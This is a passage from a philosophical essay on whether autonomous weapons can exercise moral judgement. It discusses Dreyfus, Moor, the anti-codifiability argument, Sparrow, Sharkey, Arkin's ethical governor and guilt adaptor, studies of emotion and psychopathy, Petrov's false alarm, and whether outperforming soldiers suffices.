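Weizenbaum complained that another critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, had limited himself to the technical question of what computers can do. Dreyfus argued that skilled people recognise a familiar situation as a whole and pick out what matters, without following rules or working through a list of features. An experienced sergeant may feel that a street is dangerous before she notices that the children have gone indoors, and if she had to write down a rule for recognising such streets, she would leave out most of what she relies on. Dreyfus thought that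 a computer needs a list of instructions, and that no list could replace this tacit knowledge. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a commentary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes how later opponents of autonomous weapons relied on this claim.

Moor accepted Dreyfus's description of human skill but not his conclusion. We are unaware of most of what our brains do when we recognise something, so the process may follow exact laws even though it feels immediate. If those laws are computable, a machine could follow them.

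Dreyfus also predicted in 1972 that further significant progress in artificial intelligence was extremely unlikely, and he was wrong. Moor himself observed in 1979 that computers were poor at puns, which today's language models explain easily. But Dreyfus was largely right that writing down the rules would not work. Programmers tried for decades to write the rules of language by hand, and today's models succeeded by learning patterns from examples instead.

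The ability to recognise a situation as a whole can fail. The crew of the Vincennes saw an attacking fighter in the data from a climbing airliner, an error known as scenario fulfilment. A routine list of checks, starting with the altitude, might have prevented it.

### The anti-codifiability argument

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned these doubts into an explicit argument about weapons in 2015. They were dissatisfied with objections that better technology could remove, such as poor target recognition, and wanted one that would apply to any future machine. *Should we stop killer robots?* sets out the core of it in three steps:

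1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

To reach a conclusion about war, the argument also needs a premise from just war theory, that whoever decides to kill in war must be capable of moral judgement. If that is true, armies have a strong reason not to let these weapons make that decision.

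The second premise is the anti-codifiability thesis, and its best-known source is John McDowell's paper "Virtue and Reason" (1979). McDowell took from Aristotle the idea that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However subtle the code, he wrote, there would be cases "in which a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy went further with moral particularism, the view that moral judgement responds to the details of each case and does not work through general principles at all. For example, the pleasure an action gives somebody usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure counts against the torture.

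One need not be a particularist to accept the premise. John Stuart Mill thought a single principle lay behind all morality, but he also held that nobody could frame rules of conduct that needed no exceptions. Other philosophers say that applying even a correct principle takes judgement, because the principle cannot specify every situation it covers. If so, nobody could give a machine judgement by supplying it with principles.

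Purves and his colleagues leave open whether moral judgement instead requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and verdicts about cases until they fit together. They hold that a programmed computer could have none of these. Critics object that this could be false, and Purves and his colleagues reply that if it is true, it is true of every possible machine. That reply clarifies their claim but gives no reason to believe it. They also spend little time on the first premise, which turned out to be more vulnerable.

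### A radar on a school roof

The Israeli Harpy drone detects radar signals, compares them with a database of friendly radars, and dives on the source of any signal that has no match. This should spare most civilians, because they seldom operate radars that resemble an air-defence battery's. But Sharkey points out that the drone cannot distinguish a battery's radar from one on top of a school.

A programmer who learns of this could forbid attacks on school roofs. Suppose the pupils are then evacuated and the enemy moves its air-defence headquarters into the building. The new clause protects the headquarters, so the programmer adds an exception for schools that have closed. One night, families from a bombed district are asleep in the empty classrooms, and the exception allows the attack. Each change was sensible but covered only what the programmer had thought of. The later clauses also depend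 on facts that a radar receiver cannot detect, such as who is sleeping downstairs.

The same thing happens with rules about people. A robot might be allowed to attack only those who carry weapons, but *Robots and Respect* notes that men in many parts of the world carry them as a matter of honour. A weapon that attacks only tanks may attack a decommissioned one in a playground while children are climbing on it. A badly wounded soldier separated from his comrades is no longer a lawful target, even if he has had no chance to surrender, but a robot may mistake him for a soldier lying in ambush.

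Sharkey compares a program to a knitting pattern, in which someone has to specify every step. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and the 1949 convention relies on common sense, so neither gives a programmer a set of features to look for.

These examples show that short rules fail. McDowell makes the stronger claim that no amount of repair would be enough, which no number of examples can establish. An engineer could also reply that a robot should hold its fire in any case its rules do not cover, as Arkin's governor does when no obligation to attack applies. In an unforeseen case, the robot would then miss a target instead of killing a civilian. This protects civilians only if the robot can recognize that the case is unforeseen. The radar on the school matched the rule, so this safeguard would not have stopped the drone.

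### Whether to strike at all

Programmers would have the most trouble writing rules for what Sharkey calls the hard proportionality problem, deciding whether to strike at all. In his easy problem, choosing the weapon and where to aim it, the options can be compared by expected casualties, but the hard problem has no common measure. A commander has to ask, for instance, whether the strike would turn the local population against her, and Sharkey calls the list of such questions endless.

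*Robots and Respect* argues that judging an attack also depends on whether there is another way to gain the same advantage, what would follow from waiting, how likely a second chance is, and how the enemy would respond. Suppose a bridge is carrying ammunition to an offensive planned for the next morning. If the enemy cancels the offensive at noon, the bridge becomes a far less valuable target, though every vehicle and person on it looks the same. Sparrow finds it hard to imagine a computer making such assessments without human-level general intelligence.

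Many of these questions call for forecasts, and a machine might come to predict the enemy's response better than a commander does. But no forecast can determine how much military advantage would justify a given loss of civilian life. Sharkey describes that as a "qualitative and subjective decision" which accountable commanders must make from experience. Calling it "subjective" creates a problem for his argument. If the answer depended only on the commander's attitude, nobody could say that a machine's answer was worse. But if experienced commanders can see that some answers are better, a machine might learn to identify them from the commanders' decisions. For his argument to work, some answers must be better than others even though no formula produces them. The legal standard of a reasonable commander rests on roughly the same assumption.

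### A realm of meanings

Sparrow's deepest objection is that "ethics is a realm of meanings". Intentionally killing a person is usually murder, but it may be a lawful act between combatants in war, self-defence, or an execution a state orders after a fair trial. A camera might record much the same movements each time, so telling these killings apart requires applying concepts such as intention, rights, legitimacy and justice.

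Sparrow also argues that even a set of rules that separated murder from every other kind of killing would not capture why murder is a great evil. People understand that only through murder's place in a wider network of moral and emotional responses. A robot could therefore classify every killing correctly and still not know what is wrong with murder. He considers the idea that suitable programming could make a robot behave ethically a form of behaviourism, which treats a mental capacity as nothing more than a pattern of behaviour.

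ELIZA is the obvious warning against judging by behaviour, because people believed it understood them when it was only rearranging their words. But those conversations were short, and longer ones would expose it. Its creator, Weizenbaum, remarked that one cannot imagine a human being who could imitate ELIZA and do nothing more. ELIZA shows that passing an easy test proves little, but it doesn't show that this is true of every possible test.

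Sparrow's first point has weakened since 2016, when he expected that no computer would be able to apply concepts like intention and legitimacy reliably for the foreseeable future. Language models now apply them to written cases in detail, and often well. This progress does not affect his second point, which concerns a kind of understanding that correct behaviour cannot establish. That also makes the point difficult to use as a reason for policy. We have only behaviour to judge other people by too, and as Moor says, we regularly judge them competent without examining how they work inside. Sparrow could answer that other people are built as we are, and respond to a killing with horror as we do. His objection would then depend on whether those emotional responses are part of moral knowledge or only accompany it.

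### Systems that learn from examples

The anti-codifiability argument depends on the premise that a programmer must give the machine its principles. *Should we stop killer robots?* objects that Purves and his colleagues overlooked machine learning. A learned system extracts principles from examples, so nobody has to state them, and perhaps nobody could. The commentary also mentions copying the workings of a human brain in software, which remains far off.

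Whether this defeats the argument depends on what "codifiable" means. If it means that people can write down the principles, the first premise is false, because a learned system does not need anyone to write them down. If it means that some finite set of instructions of any kind produces the right answers, the first premise is true, since a trained network is a long list of numbers with instructions for combining them. But the second premise then becomes much harder to believe. A brain is also a finite physical system, and if a computer could simulate it, a finite set of instructions would produce whatever judgement the brain has. McDowell and Dancy argued about the principles people can formulate. To defend both premises in the same sense of "codifiable", Purves and his colleagues would have to show that no computation could reproduce human judgement, and particularism alone does not establish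 that.

McDowell's unforeseen case is also a problem for machines that learn from examples. Suppose a network has learned from thousands of attacks that officers labelled lawful or unlawful, none of which involved families sheltering in a closed school. The network will still produce an answer, based on the earlier cases that the scene most resembles. An officer could also misjudge the scene, but she might notice washing hanging in the playground and wonder who had put it there.

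Language models have learned from a far wider range of material, including legal judgments, soldiers' memoirs and arguments about ethics. If a written description mentions families in the classrooms, a current model will normally recognise that they matter, even though no programmer wrote a rule about schools. But part of moral knowledge is noticing what matters before anyone has pointed it out, and the person who put the families in the description had already done much of that. A model that answers written cases well may therefore do worse when it has to judge from a camera over a dark street.

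This training also weakens Weizenbaum's claim that a computer's intelligence must be alien. He assumed that a computer would learn from experiences unlike ours, but these models learn mainly from what people have written about human experience. Their training text describes grief and fear, though the models have never been bereaved or afraid. This leaves a narrower question than Weizenbaum's, which is whether a judge or a soldier needs something that such descriptions leave out.

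Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, says that a system trained on human verdicts learns to predict what people would say, whereas someone making a moral judgement can step back from any motive or standard and ask whether it would be right to act on it. He fears that such training would fix in place the views of imperfect people at one time. A system trained on Allied bombing decisions in 1943 would have learned that burning a city could be acceptable, and testing it against other decisions from 1943 would not have revealed anything wrong. Sparks adds that a particularist machine, built without principles, would have the same limitation.

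He applies the point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to build machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences, which they would be uncertain about and would learn by observing people. Sparks replies that even a machine that had become certain of our preferences should be able to ask whether satisfying them would be right, because people can prefer terrible things. He still sees no reason to think such a machine is impossible. A language model can already criticise opinions that are common in its training data, which at least resembles stepping back. Sparks would want to know whether the criticism affects what the machine is trying to do or is only more text.

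### A proof about a railway switch

One argument applies to anything that runs on a digital computer, including learned systems as well as coded ones. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) imagine an engineer with a criminal past who delivers the software for a railway switch. A robot has the complete program and must decide whether to release her from custody. It should keep her there if any input could make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise.

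No algorithm can always tell whether switch software will endanger the workers. The proof uses the halting problem, which is determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Suppose a program H could always solve it. One could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would finish if and only if it did not finish. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Now take any program P and write switch software that runs P and endangers the workers if and only if P finishes. A robot that could always tell whether such software was dangerous could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

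The proof is sound, but it shows little about moral knowledge. The robot has the moral knowledge it needs for either case and lacks only a fact about the software. The proof does rule out a machine that always acts rightly, but Arkin never promised such a machine. Englert and colleagues call their case artificial and make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. Moor had already remarked that people seem to face the same limit, and that computers would probably be better than people at judging whether complicated programs finish.

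### Moral knowledge or reliable output

A defender of autonomous weapons could concede that machines have no moral knowledge but deny that they need any. Purves and his colleagues distinguish mistakes of moral judgement from mistakes about the facts and mistakes in carrying out a decision, and they accept that machines might make fewer of the last two. *Should we stop killer robots?* gives an example with invented figures. A soldier with sound moral judgement selects the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and often misreads the scene, while a machine that cannot use moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Purves and his colleagues still have a separate objection, that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, which *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* disputes.

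Somebody had to determine which targets were wrong before anyone could calculate the 5% figure. Moor distinguishes between clear and fuzzy standards for judging decisions. A bettor who regularly picks winning horses does not have to explain how, because anyone can check the results. But there may be no agreed list of correct grades, so we judge a professor's grading partly by the reasons given for it. Similarly, there is a clear standard for whether a target was carrying a rifle, but not for whether the attack was worth two civilian lives. A machine's error rate on the second kind of question is only as reliable as the judgement of the people who marked its answers.

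The moral knowledge could therefore belong to people instead of the machine. Sharkey gives the example of a care home owner who turns down the heating to save money until elderly residents suffer hypothermia. The authorities make the owner install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because the people who required it made the moral decision. Sharkey uses this example to argue against calling robots ethical, but supporters of autonomous weapons can use it too. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) says that the machines get their goals from us and can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes. On this view, morality is a property of the whole system, including the people in it.

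That works when people can foresee what the machine will face. A thermostat has one variable to control, and a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles on the open sea has only a few more. A robot clearing a house would face situations that nobody had considered when setting it up, and the people with the moral knowledge would be elsewhere. The machine itself would need more of that knowledge in less predictable settings.

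Some defenders want to delegate far more than targeting. MacIntosh (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that the values behind the rule of law require automating it. He defends letting machines formulate, administer and enforce the law, and by implication the law of war. One attraction is consistency, since a machine need not treat people more harshly because their neighbours killed soldiers on its side. But consistency is only as valuable as the rule being applied; the Harpy, for example, would treat every school roof alike.

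### Who checks the machine

People also disagree about right answers, so a machine's verdict may differ from an expert's without being wrong. Moor discusses MYCIN, an early medical program that recommended drugs for hospital patients with bacterial infections, using more than 200 rules taken from specialists. Experts disagreed about the correct treatment for some patients, but in a preliminary evaluation they found 75% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable. A doctor could also ask MYCIN for its reasons and judge those. Moor thought people could in principle assess a computer judge in the same way, by the quality of its legal precedents and even its theory of justice.

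MYCIN's explanations could be trusted because they listed the rules that had produced its advice. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so a persuasive justification may not describe what led to the decision. Berry (2023) notes in *The Limits of Computation* that the reasoning of such systems is often opaque, and quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 warning that people would have "no basis on which one can challenge" the machine's output. The systems best able to handle cases that no rule-writer foresaw are therefore also the hardest to check.

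A machine might instead refer difficult cases to a person. Sparrow objects that recognising a morally uncertain case takes the same ability as resolving one. This objection is too strong, because a student can know which exam questions she cannot answer, and software can measure how far a scene differs from its training data. But Sparrow is right about cases that only look routine, such as the radar signal from the school, which would not have prompted a call to headquarters.

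Testing can still be useful even though people disagree about some cases. Hardly anyone defends shooting a soldier who has clearly surrendered, so a machine that does so has failed. On a contested question, such as how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in destroying a bridge, a panel's majority verdict shows only what most of its members think, and Sparks points out that majorities have supported subordinating people because of their race or sex. The law tolerates some variation between reasonable commanders, and human commanders' judgements would be spread across that range. Thousands of robots with the same software would all make the same judgement, so an error in it would affect every robot.

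Moor defended computer decisions against Weizenbaum, but he reserved for people decisions about what our basic goals and values should be and which should come first. How much military advantage justifies a civilian's death is a question about those priorities, so by Moor's own standard people would have to answer it, even if machines then applied the answer.

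## The case that good judgement needs feeling

Sparrow holds that people understand the evil of murder through their emotional responses to it. If he is right, a robot designed without emotions would lack that understanding as well as the fear and rage that cloud a soldier's judgement. Arkin counts the absence of emotion among a robot's advantages. His opponents say that the robot would also lack compassion, and that civilians depend on compassion more than he acknowledges.

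### What compassion does on a battlefield

The best-known statement of this view is Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). It accepts that there is "some merit" in the claim that fear and rage can cloud soldiers' judgement. But it argues that emotions are also among the best safeguards civilians have, because they let a soldier identify with the people in front of him.

Human Rights Watch gives the example of a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier, yelling at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. It argues that the soldier could identify with her fear, see that the children are playing, and hold his fire. A robot might detect only one person running at it and two more with weapons. Here, shared feeling helps the soldier get a fact right, namely what these three people intend.

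However, a person can recognise fear without sharing it, as a nurse does when she sees that a parent is terrified. A system trained on enough film of families might learn to recognise a mother chasing her children from the way she runs and how small they are. The example also assumes that the soldier is calm. If he lost a friend on that street that morning, he is closer to Baumann and DeSteno's angry participants, who mistook neutral objects for guns.

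Another of the organisation's examples is harder to answer. A child points a gun at a robot, and the robot shoots. The shooting might be lawful, but a human soldier might remember his own children and show mercy that the law does not require, by trying to capture the child or going another way. Better sensors would not solve this problem, because the gun is real.

A defender of robots could use Arkin's point about self-protection to argue that a commander should forbid the robot to shoot children who threaten only the robot. That rule would protect the child more reliably than a soldier's memories of home. But someone has to think of the rule beforehand, and it covers few cases. If the child is aiming at a wounded man behind the robot, the robot needs some way to weigh one life against the other. A soldier who can hardly bear to shoot a child has a strong motive to look for a way to save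 both.

Human Rights Watch also points out that soldiers' compassion limits the people who give them orders. Even hardened troops may refuse to fire on their own people, but a ruler with an army of robots would not have to worry about that. Better engineering could make this problem worse, since more reliable robots may also be more obedient. Arkin acknowledges the concern that armies may not want to give robots the right to refuse an order, and a ruler planning to massacre protesters would certainly not want them to have it.

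It is less clear how strongly compassion restrains soldiers in practice. Human Rights Watch quotes Krishnan, an academic who has written on military robots, as claiming that most people would rather die than kill. But it also describes how armies train soldiers to kill coldly, and the 2006 survey of troops in Iraq suggests that compassion often fails. Attachment to comrades may even contribute to abuse when one of them is killed. Compassion can also be misplaced. Sharkey describes a 1990s test of a robot that cleared mines by stamping on them, losing a leg each time. An American colonel watching the test stopped it because he felt it was inhumane.

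### Patients who lost their social emotions

Some people lose these feelings through brain damage. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that normal social emotions depend on. All six were damaged as adults, four by a ruptured aneurysm and two by tumour surgery. Their intelligence was generally intact, but they had lost much of their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Disturbing pictures did not produce the usual changes in their skin conductance. The researchers compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

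Each participant responded to 50 scenarios. Eighteen had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other 21 were "personal" dilemmas about harming someone directly, for instance by pushing a person off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral or impersonal scenarios. On the personal dilemmas, the patients' odds of approving the harmful act were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the other brain-damaged group.

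The difference came from the 13 hard cases. In the eight easy cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the patients rejected the act every time. In the hard cases, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people, their odds of approving were about five times as high as those of either comparison group. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible. Without an emotional aversion to the act, they may have relied on those rules alone.

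Six patients is a small sample, and the differences from the healthy group were only just statistically significant. The results still support the view that emotion influences some moral judgements, but they do not show that the patients judged worse. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences, would say the patients were more often right. *Cold or calculating?*, a brain-imaging study, describes how critics portray utilitarians as lacking in feeling, while utilitarians say they have examined a gut reaction and rejected it. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Those patients were more emotionally aroused and less willing to sacrifice one person for several, but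 neither experiment can establish which patients were right.

There is clearer evidence that patients with ventromedial damage have trouble taking intentions into account. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, they judge mainly by outcomes, so they misjudge accidents and failed attempts to harm someone. This gives some support to Human Rights Watch's claim that understanding intentions requires feeling. But the scenarios in such experiments usually state what the person intended, whereas the soldier watching the toy guns has to work it out.

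### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy have little empathy or guilt, and many behave very badly. If moral knowledge depended on those feelings, they should also judge badly. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 dilemmas from the same set to 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic clinic, 23 other offenders there and 35 healthy men. In a separate test, stress significantly raised the hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders. Yet all three groups found personal harm less acceptable than impersonal harm, and answers did not differ significantly between groups. With only 14 psychopathic offenders, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Their average approval was higher than the other groups' in most of the personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit others.

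Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld combined 23 studies of 4,376 people in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2016). Psychopathy correlated modestly with unusual decisions in moral dilemmas (0.16) and with unusual moral reasoning (0.10), so it accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people in either.

The average may hide a narrower defect. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening people but had little effect on judgements about physically hurting them. This is some of the best evidence for the Human Rights Watch position, because it connects a weak response to other people's fear with worse judgement about causing it. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study of 443 people, also found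 that participants with strong psychopathic traits departed from the usual pattern, particularly in how far they followed moral norms.

Offenders may also give the answer they think people want to hear. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* describes a test designed to make this harder. In the test, 109 prisoners had to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he performed, although some components of the score did.

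The problem may lie less in knowing what is right than in being moved by it. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that people with high levels of these traits differed from others in what they would choose to do but not in what they judged to be right. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* discusses a related distinction in criminal law between knowing that an act is prohibited and appreciating its moral significance. Sparrow makes a similar point about robots, which could classify killings correctly without appreciating their moral significance.

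### From people to machines

A person with little compassion can therefore still give ordinary answers to most moral questions. Psychopaths are dangerous partly because another person's suffering does little to restrain their other motives, such as greed or a desire for revenge. A robot without compassion need not have those motives. Koenigs and colleagues' patients could also still become angry when provoked, and such patients rejected unfair offers unusually often in a bargaining game. The danger of removing compassion from a person depends on which motives and emotions remain, and a robot's designers do not start with a human temper.

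A robot in war may have instructions to destroy targets. If those instructions are wrong or incomplete, it has no compassion to make it hesitate. Even without a desire for revenge, it could kill a family that its orders have mistakenly classified as enemies.

The patients had also grown up with normal emotions, which may have helped them learn right from wrong. People who lost normal emotions in infancy are a closer comparison with a machine that never had them. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal damage occurred before they were sixteen months old. They behaved badly and, unlike people injured as adults, also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. This suggests that a child needs emotion to learn morality, though two cases are too few to establish it. A machine may not need to learn as a child does. Language models learn many of the same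 rules from text. Some have internal states that work a little like emotions, but nobody has shown that they need to feel anything to learn the rules.

### A robot with a guilt score

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) describe a substitute for one moral emotion, guilt. Their "ethical adaptor" is software that works alongside the ethical governor and keeps a running score called guilt. They suggest that a truly ethical machine may need emotions at some level, but they say that their robot does not experience guilt and that the word refers only to a number.

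After each attack, the robot estimates the harm it caused, using its sensors and reports from people on the ground. It then compares civilian casualties, casualties on its own side and damage to civilian buildings with what the governor predicted. If the harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the guilt score rises. Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel can also raise it. The amount added is

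guilt = a(β − θ)

Here β measures how bad the event was, as a weighted sum of friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and building damage beyond that limit, plus a term for operators' criticism. The threshold θ is set for each robot before the mission. The factor a, between 0 and 1, depends on the mission's importance and may be lower for more important missions.

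The score cannot fall during a mission, and the adaptor switches off weapons as it rises, starting with the most destructive. In one simulation, a robotic helicopter carrying guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun dropped a bomb when its estimate of civilian harm was zero. The bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building, so the score rose. When the score reaches its maximum, 100 in this test, the adaptor switches off all the weapons. The robot can then do only unarmed work, such as reconnaissance, until people review the mission or an operator explicitly takes responsibility for overriding the restriction. Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily to test the mechanism.

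This is a sensible safety device. A robot that has underestimated the damage from one bomb may well do so again, and the adaptor can take away its bombs during the mission. But it differs from human guilt because the robot's own assessment raises the score only for harm the robot did not expect. If the governor had predicted and accepted the deaths of the people in the parked taxi in Arkin's earlier simulation, those deaths would not have raised the score, though they might trouble a pilot for years. The same two civilian deaths may also add less guilt on a more important mission. The adaptor also acts only after the robot has harmed somebody, whereas compassion can prevent the first shot.

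Sharkey likens the adaptor to the thermostat in his care-home example, because it turns off weapons when a number reaches a set value, and adjusting itself does not make either device ethical. He argues that guilt requires at least an awareness of one's responsibilities, and that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name. He cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott's advice to give parts of a program names like "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND" and see whether other people still believe the program understands anything.

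The name would matter less if the only aim were to reduce civilian deaths. Arkin says a robot need not reproduce every human moral faculty to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. That may be true, but it is an argument that robots can manage without moral emotions, and the adaptor does not show that they can have them. *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* also concludes that his design falls short of moral autonomy, which would require a motivational component.

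The adaptor has no score for compassion. Arkin and colleagues say there were too few models of compassion to program it, but they contend that a robot would show compassion by strictly following the laws of war, because those laws already require a good deal of it. Sharkey replies that this is like calling his refrigerator compassionate because it has never prevented his children from taking food. The child with the gun is a better objection, because if the law permits the robot to shoot the child, obeying the law will not make the robot merciful.

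### Petrov's false alarm

Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, as someone whose judgement prevented a catastrophe. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov did not control any weapons, but his superiors would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He told them it was a false alarm.

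He had several reasons. His training had led him to expect that an American first strike would involve a huge number of missiles, and it made little sense to start a nuclear war with five. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not detected any missiles, although it could not have done so that early in their flight. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he also had "a funny feeling in my gut". In 2013 he told the BBC that he had thought the odds of the warning being real were about fifty-fifty. He also said his civilian education had helped, because his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

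Most of this was inference. A program could have made the same inference if its designers had programmed it with the low odds of a five-missile attack and required radar confirmation. The gut feeling may have been a quick summary of the same reasons, or dread of what would follow if he confirmed the attack. His interviews do not make clear which it was, and they do not suggest that compassion for Americans moved him.

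Petrov's success is weak evidence that human feeling is reliable. He distrusted his equipment because its report did not match what he expected an attack to look like. The crew of the USS Vincennes also trusted their expectations over their instruments, and they were wrong. If the missiles had been real, historians might have described Petrov's decision as scenario fulfilment too. He is famous because he was right, and we cannot infer from one case how often officers in his position would be right.

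In another Soviet case that month, people made every decision and the outcome was the opposite. On 1 September, a fighter pilot shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 after it strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. He later said he had recognised it as a civilian type of aircraft, but that this meant nothing to him because a military could convert such a plane to its own use.

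### Removing fear and rage while keeping compassion

In *Jury Still Out on Killer Robots*, Robinson (2012) agrees with Human Rights Watch that emotion is an important part of ethical decisions. He adds that fear and anger cause misconduct, and that robots might decide better than people in the narrow roles robots are likely to have. He considers the matter undecided. If compassion could be separated from fear and anger, it might be possible to keep its benefits and avoid the misconduct.

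There is some reason to think that a machine could show mercy without anger or fear. Koenigs and colleagues' patients lost much of their compassion but could still become angry, so the two do not always go together, although a robot would need the reverse. Engineers also have more freedom than the brain allows. They can build a robot that has no fear for its own survival and program it to spare people whom the law would let it kill. For a child who is spared, the result is the same whether a soldier remembered his own children or an engineer chose a cautious setting months earlier.

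The best argument that good judgement needs feeling is that people's compassion depends on their own vulnerability. A soldier understands a frightened mother because he has been afraid for someone too. Anger can also serve compassion. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and a group of Vietnamese villagers, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers. Nobody had ordered him to intervene, and a calmer man might have reported the killing and flown on.

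A machine that really felt compassion would raise another problem. Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that machines without consciousness would lack capacities, such as empathy, that humans need to make moral decisions. But conscious machines might have moral standing, which would make it troubling to create them to obey us. Sending one to war could wrong the machine as well as the people it attacked.

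Engineers can therefore leave fear and rage out of a robot, but they can reproduce compassion only as behaviour they have thought to specify or train. That may be enough for a ship's gun that fires at missiles, a task that requires little compassion. But a robot at a checkpoint or in a family's house would also need to show mercy in situations its designers had not foreseen.

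## Whether doing less wrong than humans would be enough

If engineers overcame these difficulties and a robot at a checkpoint wrongly killed fewer people than soldiers did, armies would, in Arkin's view, be right to use it, and perhaps obliged to. Some of his critics would object however good machines became.

### Actual soldiers or full compliance

Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave, so the 2006 survey of troops in Iraq is important to his argument. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* describes his standard as performing better than the average soldier. A post on the Blog of the APA sets a lower standard, arguing that states must deploy autonomous weapons once they only match the average performance of systems with a human in the loop, such as remotely piloted drones, because fewer people would then suffer the psychological harm of making life-and-death decisions.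 But remote drone crews are not under fire, so a machine might do better than a sleep-deprived infantry patrol and still do worse than a drone crew.

The case for Arkin's standard is that a commander who doesn't send a machine usually has to send soldiers instead. If the soldiers would wrongly kill five people and the machine would wrongly kill two, refusing the machine because it is imperfect means three more people die.

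Sparrow replies in *Robots and Respect* that the right standard for protecting innocent people may be perfection. Troops who kill two civilians for every ten combatants, deliberately or through negligence, could not excuse it by pointing out that other troops usually kill three. He thinks we can demand full compliance from soldiers, even though they seldom achieve it, because they have "both the power and the freedom" to comply. An army that sends a machine it cannot reasonably expect to comply could defend itself only by claiming that nothing matters except the number of civilian deaths. Full compliance still allows some civilian deaths, because the rule of proportionality permits them.

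His argument works best for crimes of anger, because a soldier who kills a prisoner in revenge could have refrained. But a soldier who has been awake for thirty hours and mistakes a broom for a rifle may have been unable to see it correctly, and it makes little sense to demand what she could not do. The commander who kept her awake may have been able to let her rest, however, and full compliance would then require him to do so.

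Sparrow also relies on two meanings of "expect". A commander can expect soldiers to comply in the sense of demanding it, but if he sends thousands of them into a city, he can also predict that some will not. The demand justifies punishing those soldiers afterwards, but it does not protect the people they kill. Sparrow shows that soldiers' bad record does not excuse a machine's wrongful killings, but he does not show that a commander should choose the option that leads to more wrongful killings.

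Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that people hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than driverless cars. People look forward to driverless cars because human error causes over 90% of traffic accidents, and they do not insist that the cars be perfect. One reason to treat weapons differently is that a pedestrian who runs a small risk from driverless cars also gets safer roads and may ride in one herself, whereas a family in a war zone may gain nothing from the army that endangers it.

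Some defenders appeal to what civilians would choose. Brian Williams, who wrote a book on the CIA's drone war against al-Qaeda, argues that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow calls this a red herring. These civilians probably did nothing to cause the conflict, yet must choose between danger from machines and danger from "poorly trained and often terrified human beings". He regards consent under such a threat as coerced, so their preference may be rational without justifying the attack.

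He is right about that, but the preference may still matter once an army has decided to attack. A hostage who asks for the sober guard instead of the drunk one has not agreed to be a hostage, but ignoring his request would be worse than granting it. A different weakness of the Pakistani evidence is that it concerns drones with human pilots.

### A worked example

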